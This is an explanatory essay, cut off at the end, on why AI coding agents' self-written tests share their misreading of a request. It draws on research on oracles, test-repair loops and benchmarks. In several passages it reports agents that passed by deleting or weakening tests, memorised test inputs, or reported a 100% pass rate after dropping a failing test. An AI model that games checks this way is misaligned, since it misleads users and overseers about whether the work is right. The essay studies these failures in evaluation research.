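# When an AI agent's own checks repeat its misreading of the task

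## What a check compares, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a software system built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It takes a request in ordinary language, plans, runs tools, changes files or records, and reports what it did. Many agents also check their own work before they report. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the usual cycle for coding agents, which write and run programs. The agent interprets a specification, writes the program and tests for it, runs the tests, repairs whatever fails and declares the change ready. A test is a short program that runs the agent's code on some input and compares the output with an expected result, the answer the test treats as correct.

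An agent that has misunderstood the request can do the wrong work, write tests that expect the wrong result, pass them all and report success in good faith. Software engineers dealt with versions of this problem long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### One request, two meanings

In an invented example, the marketing manager of an online shop asks an agent to "remove inactive customers from the mailing list". The agent takes "inactive" to mean no login for 90 days and writes a script that deletes everyone who fits. The manager meant no purchase for 12 months. Of the 1,000 customers on the list, 200 fit the agent's description, 150 fit the manager's, and 90 fit both.

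| | No purchase for 12 months | Purchase within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No login for 90 days | 90 rightly removed | 110 wrongly removed |
| Login within 90 days | 60 wrongly kept | 740 rightly kept |

The 110 customers wrongly removed include someone who bought a coat six months ago and has had no reason to log in since. The 60 wrongly kept include someone who browses every week but last bought anything two years ago. The outcome is wrong for 170 people, yet every test passes. The tests confirm that a customer who last logged in 91 days ago is removed, that one who logged in 89 days ago stays, and that the finished list has 800 names. These are reasonable tests, since programmers often make mistakes at the boundary of a rule.

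The *intent* is what the user wants to be true when the work is done, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The *request* is what the user wrote or said, including any specification that came with it. The *reading* is the interpretation of the request that the agent works from. The finished *work* is the list of 800 names. A *misreading* is a reading that differs from the intent in a way that changes what counts as a correct result. A *self-check* is any test, review or inspection that the agent designs and applies to its own work. It compares the work with the reading, so it checks the work against the request and the intent only to the extent that the reading has them right.

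Sion and April put much the same chain into symbols. They write R for what the stakeholder requires, S for the written specification, W for assumptions about the environment (that the shop's login dates are accurate, say) and P for the program. Development has gone right when two conditions hold:

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

These conditions mean that anything meeting the specification S gives the stakeholder what they require, R, if the assumptions about the world are true, and that the program P meets S. But the agent has no direct access to the meaning of S. It forms an interpretation, Ŝ, and derives both the program and its own tests from Ŝ. It then repairs the program until the tests pass. A full set of passes is therefore evidence that P satisfies Ŝ. It is evidence about S only if Ŝ and S agree, and evidence about R only if S also determines R.

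The chain can break in two places, and in the mailing list example it breaks at the less obvious one. Sion and April define the shared misreading as Ŝ ≠ S: the specification settles the question, and the agent misreads it. If the manager had written "inactive, meaning no purchase for 12 months", a colleague with only the request could have spotted the error. But the manager wrote just "inactive". Nothing in the request contradicts the login reading, and a colleague might well have chosen it too. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the result depends on, so rereading it won't supply what is missing.

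### Verification and validation

Software engineering's distinction between verification and validation closely fits this gap. In the textbook chapter *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) define verification as checking that an implementation is consistent with a specification, and validation as assessing how far a system meets the user's real needs. They credit the distinction to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described validation as "building the right system" and verification as "building the system right". It goes back at least to Boehm's *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979), and NASA makes the same distinction in its guidance on software requirements.

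People often blur verification and validation in practice. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examined Space Shuttle software, observed that practitioners no longer tried to separate them and treated both as one effort to make sure the software works. Merging the terms may do little harm in a team that talks to its customer every week, but it is misleading when an agent checks its own work, because the agent may have done only verification.

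Pezzè and Young point out that "specification" and "implementation" are roles, not particular documents. A design can be the implementation of a broader design and the specification for the code beneath it. In the mailing-list case, the agent's reading serves as the specification, and the tests are good verification against that reading. The same chapter calls a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification and useful if it meets its actual goals. By these definitions, the agent's script is dependable but not useful.

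In Pezzè and Young's account, validation necessarily involves human judgment. When it compares a specification with a final product, it mostly concerns decisions that the specification left open, such as the meaning of "inactive". But Pezzè and Young count checking a specification for ambiguity as part of verification, so an agent could in principle notice that "inactive" has two plausible meanings without knowing which one the manager had in mind. It would still need the manager, or some evidence of what the manager wants, to choose between them.

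Once somebody has made the choice, the question becomes one of verification rather than validation. In Pezzè and Young's example of a car's dashboard display, if usability specialists decide that the fuel gauge should stay visible whenever the tank is below a quarter full, testers have a definite property to verify. "No purchase for 12 months" would work the same way if the manager stated it at the start. This is the idea behind acceptance criteria, which are conditions that the user and agent agree on before the work begins.

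### Where the expected result comes from

Every test needs an expected result, and testers call the source of that result an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, but Barr and colleagues object that this work doesn't address what the right output would be.

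Barr and colleagues make the idea precise by imagining a perfect oracle, G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. Nobody has access to G except in trivial cases, but it provides a standard for judging a real oracle D. Writing D(a) for "D accepts behaviour a", they define two properties:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

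An unsound oracle produces false passes, in which wrong work passes the check, and an incomplete oracle produces false alarms, in which correct work fails it.

For each customer on the mailing list, the agent's oracle requires the customer to be removed if their last login was more than 90 days ago and kept otherwise. It accepts all 1,000 outcomes. The ground truth, which depends on purchases, accepts only 830, so the other 170 are false passes. If the agent had produced the list the manager wanted, the same oracle would have rejected the outcomes for those 170 customers. These rejections would have been false alarms, and an agent that repairs its work until the tests pass would have replaced the right list with a wrong one.

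Barr and colleagues sort 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle involved, which helps show whether the agent could have found a better one. The largest group, 317, concerns oracles that come from a formal specification, but the manager supplied only one ambiguous word. Another 245 concern oracles that testers derive from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the system. These are more promising, because if the shop had cleaned its list last year by purchase date, the old script would be a clue to the manager's intent, though the manager may want something different this time. A further 76 deal with implicit oracles, which catch behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash, but the agent's script didn't crash. The remaining 56 address what to do when there is no automated oracle, in which case, according to the survey, the final source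 of information is the human.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes the same point about AI-generated code. He calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. In his example, someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every repeated number. A typical model writes code for the first. A test that expects [1, 2, 3, 4] will pass, but if the user wanted the second, it is a false pass. Lahiri argues that code can be tested against a specification, but only the user can judge whether the specification itself is correct.

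The argument seems right about authority, but it oversimplifies users a little, because they may not already have a complete answer. The manager may never have thought about a customer who signed up yesterday and has bought nothing yet. Asking can prompt users to decide what they want as well as reveal what they already intended.

### Failures that look the same from outside

A user who sees tests pass and later finds the result wrong cannot tell the cause from that alone. At least three failures other than a repeated misreading can look the same to the user, and they need different fixes.

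The most common gap in a check is that its tests cover too few cases. Pezzè and Young quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing can show the presence of faults, but not their absence." Their example is a Java method that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at one per nanosecond would take about 585 years (Pezzè and Young give 30,000). A check can also require too little of each output. Lahiri describes a specification, written by the language model GPT-4, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that none repeat, so an empty result always satisfies it, yet expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

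Sion and April observed an agent that read its task correctly but tested its work incompletely. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, built three small software services, five times each. One service handled payments and used idempotency keys, labels that let a system recognise a repeated payment request and avoid charging twice. The specification required the keys to belong to the user, not to a single login session. The agent got this right in every run but never wrote a test for it. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the keys to the session, all of the agent's own tests still passed.

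More tests would have caught that fault, but more tests of the same kind wouldn't catch the error in the mailing list. The agent could write one for each of the 1,000 customers and every one would pass, because the expected results all come from the login rule.

An agent can also fit its work to the tests. If it stops as soon as the visible tests pass, those tests act as its reward, and many more programs will pass a handful of tests than will meet the specification. Researchers usually expose this with hidden tests, which they withhold from the agent and use afterwards to judge its work. Sion and April cite two benchmarks. On SpecBench, frontier agents passed the visible tests on large programming tasks but failed hidden ones that combined several features, and some of the programs had memorised the test inputs. ImpossibleBench uses tasks whose tests contradict their specifications, so any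 pass reveals a shortcut, and some agents passed by deleting tests. In the mailing list example, the manager might supply five sample customers with the right outcome for each, and the agent might write a script that handles those five by name. The expected results would be right, but the script would evade their purpose. An agent that has misread the task writes its tests in good faith, but they match its mistaken understanding of the task.

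Sion and April's agent showed neither gaming nor misreading, and its programs passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs. Sion and April suspect that a strong model and precise specifications prevented both failures. Their account of how a shared misreading arises is therefore an argument rather than a measured result. Experiments in which models write tests after seeing faulty code test that account more directly.

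A knowingly false report contradicts the agent's own records. Suppose the script crashes at the 600th customer and the log records the crash, but the agent tells the manager that it has processed the whole list. In the misreading case, the records and the report agree. The plan describes a login rule, the script applies it, the tests confirm it, and the agent reports that it has removed 200 inactive customers. "Sincere" here means only that the report matches the records, and it takes no view on whether an agent has beliefs. A reviewer who compares the report with the log will catch the false claim about the crash, but will find every statement about the mailing-list job accurate to the records unless they ask what the manager meant by "inactive".

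## How one misreading enters both the work and its check

The agent in the mailing-list example made only one mistake, which was to read "inactive" as "no login for 90 days". It then used that reading to choose which customers to test, write down what should happen to each, and decide what to change when a test failed. These steps would all have been sensible if the reading had been right.

### Choosing the cases and the answers

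The agent tested day 89 and day 91 because day 90 is the cutoff in its rule. The rule doesn't involve purchases, so the agent had no reason to invent a test customer who bought a coat six months ago and hadn't logged in since.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much a tester overlooks when it has only the request. They asked Claude models to write small Python functions from short tickets that left some edge cases unstated. The tester, also a Claude model, wrote tests from the same ticket and was told to cover invalid inputs and boundary values. One function, "clamp", forces a number into a given range. All six buggy drafts of it accepted a range whose lower limit was above its upper limit, and the tests caught this in only two. Across the eight main tasks, the tests caught 18 of 30 buggy drafts. When the tester also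 had the full rules for each function, it caught all 30.

The model couldn't reliably supply the missing rules itself. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked it to derive them from the ticket, tests based on its list caught 47% of the bugs that tests based on the human list caught. For "clamp", it wrote a rule about equal limits but none about reversed limits. With a prompt that stressed errors and boundaries, its tests caught all the missed bugs, but the model then made up requirements. For example, it required a Roman-numeral converter to reject lowercase "iv", and its tests wrongly failed a third of the correct drafts.

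Testing the right customer doesn't help either if the expected result comes from the misreading. The agent might include the coat buyer in its tests, but it would expect the script to remove that customer, and the test would pass. Haeri and Ghelichi give a similar case, a function that converts column numbers into spreadsheet letters. Three separately generated test suites all tested column 0 and expected an error, whereas the reference solution returns an empty string. An error is a reasonable guess, which is probably why all three suites expected one.

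### Deciding what to repair

A failing test shows that the work and the expected result disagree, but not which is wrong. The agent decides that based on its own reading of the task. Suppose the new script fails a test from last year, still in the shop's code, that expects recent buyers to stay on the list. An agent that believes in the login rule would think the old test is out of date, so it would "correct" the test to match the rule and throw away the best available clue to what the manager wants. If a coding slip had kept the coat buyer on the list, one of the agent's own tests might have failed, and the agent would have corrected the script to match the same rule.

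Haeri and Ghelichi observed this kind of repair in a function that turns a number of seconds into text. The right output for 3,600 seconds was "1h", because the rules said to leave out zero values. A tester without that rule expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the code to match. None of the functions repaired this way ended up correct, but all of them did when the same tester had the rule and the repair procedure stayed the same.

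Misjudging whether the code or the test is wrong may not be the most common problem, though. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that develops tests and code together, reports that less than 10% of its failed cases came from repairing correct code to satisfy a bad test or discarding a good test to suit bad code. In most failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the repository's held-out tests, so by the end the agent saw no conflict between its code and its tests. The paper attributes these failures partly to the model's limited understanding of the task, although merely incomplete tests would produce the same pattern.

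Some agents settle the disagreement by weakening the test. In a case study of automated test repair, *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent replaced a strict equality check with a condition that was trivial to meet. After failing several times to repair a navigation test, it deleted the test and reported a 100% pass rate for the rest. According to the study, this happened because the system had no model of what each test was meant to establish. Without one, a change that makes a test pass looks like a successful repair.

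### Why repair can make matters worse

A repair loop needs some measure of progress, and usually it is the tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a careful version called SecGent. It generates one functional test and one security test for each task and then freezes them, so that the agent can't edit a test to get a pass. Let f and s be 1 when the functional and security tests pass and 0 when they fail. A repaired program with scores f′ and s′ replaces the current one only if

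f′ ≥ f and s′ ≥ s, with at least one of the two strictly greater.

This prevents a repair from fixing one thing and breaking another. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the whole system raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure on the benchmark's own tests from 81.2% with a plain prompt to 92.1%. But the rule relies only on the two generated tests. If the functional test expects the wrong result, a correct program scores f = 0. A repair that makes the program return that wrong result scores f′ = 1, and the rule keeps it. SecGent discards test suites that won't run, but this doesn't remove a test that runs and expects the wrong result.

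Neither freezing the tests nor letting the agent revise them protects against a misreading. Haeri and Ghelichi built a loop in which the agent reflected on the ticket, wrote tests and code, and could then change both for up to three rounds. It produced correct code 72% of the time, the same rate as a simpler procedure in which the tester worked from the ticket and covered edge cases. With the full rules, the figure was 100%. They note that such a loop can rewrite a correct test to match buggy code.

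A loop that stops when work and tests agree will stop whether they agree on the right goal or the wrong one. A more persistent agent will reach both kinds of agreement more often. Sion and April call agreement on the wrong goal a common-mode failure, meaning that one cause makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together. They borrow the idea from the software researchers Knight and Leveson, who found that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail in correlated ways. A program and tests written by the same agent have much more in common than programs written by separate teams.

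Earlier models already had trouble with this procedure. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reported that models made clear gains on basic programming problems when they repaired their code against a benchmark's tests, but struggled when they had to use tests they had written themselves.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

Passing its own checks is only weak evidence that an agent has read a request correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads 80% of requests correctly. Its work ends up passing its own checks 95% of the time when it has read the request correctly and 93% of the time when it has misread it. The pass rates are close because most failures come from coding slips, which can happen under either reading. The rate is slightly lower for misread requests because the agent sometimes sees signs of its mistake, as when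 it notices that it is about to delete people who placed orders yesterday.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the reading is right after a pass:

P(right | pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.93) = 0.76 / 0.946 ≈ 80.3%

So the pass has raised confidence in the reading by about a third of a percentage point. Now suppose that somebody who knows what the user wants supplies the expected results. Right work still passes 95% of the time, but work based on a misreading passes only 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 jobs, the two checks give these results:

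| | Passes among 800 right readings | Passes among 200 misreadings | Right readings among all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's self-check | 760 | 186 | 760 of 946 (80.3%) |
| Independent check | 760 | 40 | 760 of 800 (95%) |

Both checks pass correctly read work equally often, so they differ only in how often they pass misread work. Before any check, the odds that the agent read the task correctly are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the pass rate under a right reading divided by the pass rate under a misreading. For the self-check, that ratio is 0.95/0.93, or about 1.02, which raises the odds to 4.09 to 1. For the independent check, it is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises them to 19 to 1. A self-check that passed 99.9% of the time under either reading would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

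A failed self-check isn't much evidence of a misreading either. The self-check fails in 40 of the 800 jobs that the agent read correctly and 14 of the 200 that it misread, so 74% of the failures come from jobs it read correctly. For the independent check, only 20% of the failures come from such jobs.

In practice, work that passes an agent's own tests can be only slightly more likely to be correct than its work overall. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build features in stages, 52.7% of the stages that ended with passing self-tests also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The failures include errors of every kind, not only misreadings.

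### Why more tests add so little

Running a weak check many times adds little confidence, even if each new suite gives independent evidence. Each pass would multiply the odds that the reading is right by about 1.02. Ten passes in a row would bring confidence in the reading to 83%, and reaching 95% would take 74. Even work based on the right reading would have only about a 2% chance of passing all 74 suites.

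Test suites written from the same reading of a task expect the same results, so it is too generous to assume that they fail independently. A misread job that gets through one will probably get through the next. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI code review. If two independent checks each passed 93% of misread work, about 86% would get through both. If the checks shared the same blind spots, the figure would stay near 93%, and the second check would add almost nothing.

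Haeri and Ghelichi tested this on 29 buggy programs for six tasks whose correct behaviour comes from published standards or common library conventions. One test suite written from the ticket caught 9 of the bugs. Two suites together caught 15, and so did eight. The other 14 bugs involved details that none of the eight suites covered, such as leading zeros in an internet address or a duration with no unit. A single suite written from the rules caught all 29. These bugs come from gaps in the ticket, so they are more like the manager's undefined "inactive" than a misreading of a clear instruction.

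Making the tests more sensitive doesn't solve this problem. Testers often judge a suite by planting small faults in a correct program and counting how many the suite catches, a method called mutation testing. For the function that writes durations, the suite that wrongly expected "1h 0m 0s" caught all 18 planted faults, and the suite written from the rules caught 14. The first suite scored higher partly because it rejected so much, including the correct program.

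More tests based on the same reading can still catch coding mistakes. An agent that tests day 89 and day 91 will find out if it reversed the comparison, so that the script removes recent visitors and keeps the rest, but it won't find out that the manager meant purchases rather than visits.

### Tests written after faulty code

A misreading can reach the tests through the code as well as directly from the agent's interpretation. A tester who looks at a program before writing tests may mistake what it does for what it should do. Language models are especially prone to this because they generate text one piece at a time, and everything already in the session influences the next piece. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the size of this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*.

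Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each wrote ten solutions to every task in three benchmarks of Python problems. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, MBPP has 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 more realistic ones that often require external libraries. All three benchmarks include reference solutions and tests for judging the models' solutions.

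The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output. They dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, since those faults would be too easy to find, and for each task they kept the program that failed the fewest tests. The overall detection rates are low partly because of this selection, so the comparison between ways of writing the tests is more informative than the rates themselves.

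The main comparison had two arms. One imitated an ordinary coding session, in which the model received the task, the faulty program appeared in the conversation as its own answer, and the user then asked for unit tests. In the other, the model saw only the task description in a new session. A test suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written with the faulty program in the conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. All five models detected more faults when they saw only the description, by between 7.9 points (Llama 3.3) and 17.7 points (GPT-4.1-mini), and every difference was statistically significant.

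Konstantinou and colleagues also varied what the model saw, and how they prompted it, outside the coding session:

| How the model wrote its tests | Average fall in detection against the description alone |
|---|---|
| From the description and the faulty code | 13.2 points |
| From the faulty code only | 15.1 points |
| After summarising the code | 15.5 points |
| After reasoning step by step | 13.4 points |
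| With verification questions afterwards | 13.4 points |
| In the same session as the coding | 11.7 points |

The paper states these averages. Its figures for each of the five models average 14.4 points for step-by-step reasoning and 12.7 for the coding session, but the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

The top two rows show that adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points when the model could already see the faulty code. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. Even with the correct task description, the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. An agent checking its own work is usually in the same position, since its session still contains the user's request.

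Two prompting techniques failed to remove the disadvantage of having seen the code. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step about the expected behaviour before writing tests. Chain-of-verification has it write a test suite, answer questions designed to expose mistakes, and then revise. Summarising the code did worst, perhaps because an accurate summary of a faulty program describes the fault as intended behaviour.

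Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests with chain-of-verification than from the description alone (7,789 against 4,374) but detected fewer faults, so the number of tests doesn't explain the results. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain them either. It was above 90% in nearly every condition and didn't correlate with fault detection.

Haeri and Ghelichi found a stronger effect in a smaller experiment with 24 buggy programs. A tester working from the ticket caught 7 of them without seeing the code and none after seeing it. A tester with the full rules caught all 24 either way, so seeing the code did no harm when the tester had another source for the expected results.

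#### Vague descriptions

The advantage of the description could depend on how clear it is. To test this, Konstantinou and colleagues used three weakened versions of each MBPP task, which an earlier study had produced by removing information, making the wording vaguer, or altering the syntax and formatting. Tests written from the weakened descriptions alone still beat tests written with the code in view, by 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points respectively. For some models, they also beat tests written from the original descriptions, though not consistently.

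This is encouraging for requests that are merely sloppy, but it is weaker evidence about requests like the manager's. MBPP tasks are introductory exercises, and a model can often guess the intended function from a vague description because one reading is obvious. A tester in a fresh session would have no obvious reading of "inactive".

#### Running the right case and expecting the wrong answer

Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it checks an output that differs between the faulty program and the reference solution, whether or not the test's expected output is correct. It detects the fault only if the expected output is also correct. In the mailing-list example, a test that includes the coat buyer and asserts that the script removes them triggers the fault but doesn't detect it.

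Tests written from the description detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. Tests written with the code in view more often reached an input where the program went wrong, but then didn't detect the fault. This fits the explanation that their expected results were copied from the code. That is still an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues didn't directly measure how many expected results were wrong, or whether they matched the faulty program's output. A test can also trigger a fault and miss it because its expected result is one that neither the correct nor the faulty program gives.

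#### From faults to misreadings

The experiment covers faults in general, and many aren't misreadings. A model that writes a loop one step too short may still have understood the task. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't sort the faults by cause, so the 11-point gap doesn't measure how often misunderstandings carry over into tests. The programs were also small, and most of the models were cheaper than the strongest ones available in 2026. There is some evidence that the effect runs in the same direction elsewhere. Sion and April found that a verifier in a fresh context caught more planted faults in small services than the builder's own tests did.

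Because the experiment used only faulty programs, it did not measure false alarms. Tests written from the description might also reject more correct programs, which would make their results harder to interpret.

Even the tests written from the description alone missed three-quarters of the faults. As a rough illustration, suppose that misread work passes a check as often as these faults did, while right work still passes 95% of the time. In the earlier calculation, a pass from tests written in the coding session would then raise confidence in the reading from 80% to 81.5%, and a pass from tests written from the description alone would raise it to 83.5%. If misread work passed only one time in five, a pass would raise it to 95%.

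## How much a passing self-check tells in practice

In the invented example above, a passing self-check multiplied the odds of a correct reading by only 1.02. *FeatureArc* contains enough data to calculate a similar figure for real agents, though that figure covers correct work in general, not just correct readings of the task.

The researchers took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and split each into 2 to 10 stages, 263 in total. At every stage the agent received a requirements document with acceptance criteria, and an interface contract that fixed details such as function names and error messages. It worked in one continuous session, built on its own earlier code and ran whatever checks it chose. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the new behaviour, but the agent never learned the result. Ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted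 every stage, for 2,630 attempts.

### What a pass was worth

Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, and as mentioned earlier, 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, against 50.4% of all stages. Converting the published percentages back into approximate counts gives this table:

| Agent's own tests at the end | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests | All stages |
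|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,023 | 918 | 1,941 |
| Failed | 166 | 201 | 367 |
| No clear result | 137 | 185 | 322 |
| Total | 1,326 | 1,304 | 2,630 |

Correct work ended with a passing self-check 77% of the time (1,023 of 1,326), and incorrect work 70% (918 of 1,304). A pass was therefore about 1.1 times as likely on correct work as on incorrect work. It raised the odds that the work was correct from 1.02:1 to 1.11:1.

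Differences in difficulty between stages could distort this comparison, so the researchers also looked at 161 stages where some agents finished with their own tests passing and others with their own tests failing. On average, 52.9% of the agents whose own tests passed also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those whose own tests failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, the rates across all its stages were 68.6% after a pass and 68.1% after a failure.

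Whether the previous stage had passed the hidden tests predicted the next stage's result much better than the agent's self-test did. After a stage that had passed, 70.2% of next stages also passed, and a passing self-test raised this only to 71.3%. After a failed stage, 22.6% passed, or 24.5% with a passing self-test. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. If the marketing manager next asked for a farewell discount for everyone removed from the mailing list, the agent would probably send it to the wrong 200 people, and its tests of the email would pass.

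Testing can improve an agent's work even when the final pass is only weak evidence that the work is correct. Agents repair the failures they find, so most jobs end with a pass whether or not the work is correct. An earlier test may still have exposed a coding slip that the agent then fixed. The ratio of 1.1 measures how much a reader learns from the final result, not how much the tests improved the work.

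### Checks that covered every criterion

To find out whether the agents were just careless about what they tested, the researchers had three language models label each run. A person independently labelled 180 stages and agreed with the models about test coverage in 161. The agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of stages. Of these stages, 54.9% passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of those where the checks covered only some criteria.

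When the researchers compared agents on the same stage, the gap between broader and narrower tests was 12 points (50.4% against 38.5%), more than twice the gap between passing and failing self-tests. A reviewer may therefore learn more from which criteria an agent checked than from whether the checks passed. The broader tests may not have caused the better results, since an agent that understands a task well may write both better code and broader tests.

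Even so, 45% of the stages with full coverage failed. Many of these failures followed an earlier error that the agent hadn't noticed, so the researchers set those aside and examined 239 false passes. In each, the agent was either on the first stage or building on a stage that had passed, its checks exercised every criterion, and its own tests passed. The diagnosis was "wrong logic or a misread specification" in 54.4% of these cases and a missed case or partial implementation in 24.3%.

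The hidden tests might have demanded things that no agent could have known. The first author checked this in a random sample of 60 such stages, tracing the first expectation that each agent's work failed to meet:

| Where the expectation came from | Stages |
|---|---|
| Stated in the current or an earlier specification | 34 |
| Implied by the specifications | 12 |
| Implied by the code the agent started with | 14 |
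| None of these | 0 |

In this sample, then, the agent always had access to the information it needed. Only one person did the tracing, and only for the first failed expectation, but the result makes it unlikely that unfair tests explain most of the 239.

The 54.4% figure doesn't show how many agents misread their task, because "wrong logic or a misread specification" covers both an agent that typed the wrong comparison sign and one that misunderstood a requirement. Misreadings could make up a small part of that 54.4% or nearly all of it, and some of the missed cases may come from misreadings too. Some failures in the wider data look more like oversight. In 236 failed stages, the hidden tests wouldn't compile against the agent's code, often because a function or other named item was missing. The current specification contained 44.1% of the missing names, so the agents probably overlooked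 those.

The experiment also did not test unstated intent. A language model wrote the specifications from the reference code and the hidden tests, and the researchers dropped five candidate tasks because their tests for the whole feature required behaviour that no specification mentioned. A request to remove "inactive" customers would presumably have been dropped too. With a request that vague, a passing self-check should be even weaker evidence, because the agent has less to correct its reading against, but *FeatureArc* has no data on that.

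### Failing tests that agents dismissed

A failing self-test could have warned the user, but in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, agents attributed the failure to something unrelated or already present. They could easily have checked this by running the same test on the code from before their changes, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. But without a test run from before the agent's change, neither the agent nor the user can tell whether a dismissal was justified. If the shop's old test for recent buyers passed before the agent installed its script and fails afterwards, the agent's change broke it, and someone should check whether the old test or the new rule matches what the manager wants.

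### Whether writing tests improves the work

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, looked at the effect on the work itself. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. Habits differed enormously between models. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file in 2.4% of its attempts and resolved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. These are different models, so the contrast says little about testing. Chen and colleagues therefore ran four models again with instructions that encouraged or discouraged new test files:

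| Model | New instruction | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the tests made no difference. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and both models that the researchers discouraged from writing tests did slightly worse. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code, so the experiment didn't compare testing with no testing. Each model attempted each issue only once under each instruction, and chance alone can change individual outcomes. GPT-5.2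 solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

Many of these test files contained few actual tests. On the issues it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check a value against a condition. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but the agent still has to judge from its own reading of the task whether the value looks right. If the agent never wrote down the result it expected, a reviewer can't inspect it afterwards.

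*TDD-Agent* found a clearer benefit from self-written tests, using a system that has to write tests first and can then revise both the tests and the code for up to ten rounds. The task was to fill in 455 missing functions from eight Python repositories, and solutions were scored with each repository's own tests, which the agent couldn't see. GPT-5-mini solved 68.4% of the problems by writing the code directly, 72.1% when it also reread and revised the code without tests, and 78.2% with the full system. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 73.6%, 81.5% and 90.8%. In most of the remaining failures, the agent's final code passed its own tests.

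### Wrong expected results or missing cases

*TDD-Agent* separates wrong expected results from missing cases by running the agent's tests from its false passes on the repository's reference code. Tests that pass there are valid but too weak to detect the fault in the agent's code. If they fail, they require behavior that the correct program doesn't have. Both kinds occurred with all three models in the study, so neither explanation is enough by itself.

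*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to counting shared mistakes. It examined 249 failed programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to simulate how structures behave under load. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or error. The 71 include technical errors as well as misreadings of the request, and many also involved tests that covered too little.

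*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) gives a higher estimate. In this analysis of 2,980 failures on 45 difficult tasks, the AI data company Turing attributes 38.4% of the failures to misreading the problem and 28.8% to omitting or only partly handling a stated requirement. In one misreading, an agent working on clinical data applied the right rule to the wrong group of patients, then checked its output against the same interpretation. But Turing sells this kind of task and classifies failures by the trap each task contains. The 38.4% comes from only 18 tasks, so it depends heavily on which traps the designers chose to build and shouldn't be taken as the rate of misreading in ordinary work.

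#### Valid tests that miss faults

There is good evidence that agents can understand a specification and still test it badly. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents specifications with a median length of about 5,600 words for 165 command-line programs, and asked them to write a complete test suite for each program without seeing it. The researchers then ran each suite on a correct version of its program and on an average of 74 faulty versions, each of which broke one requirement.

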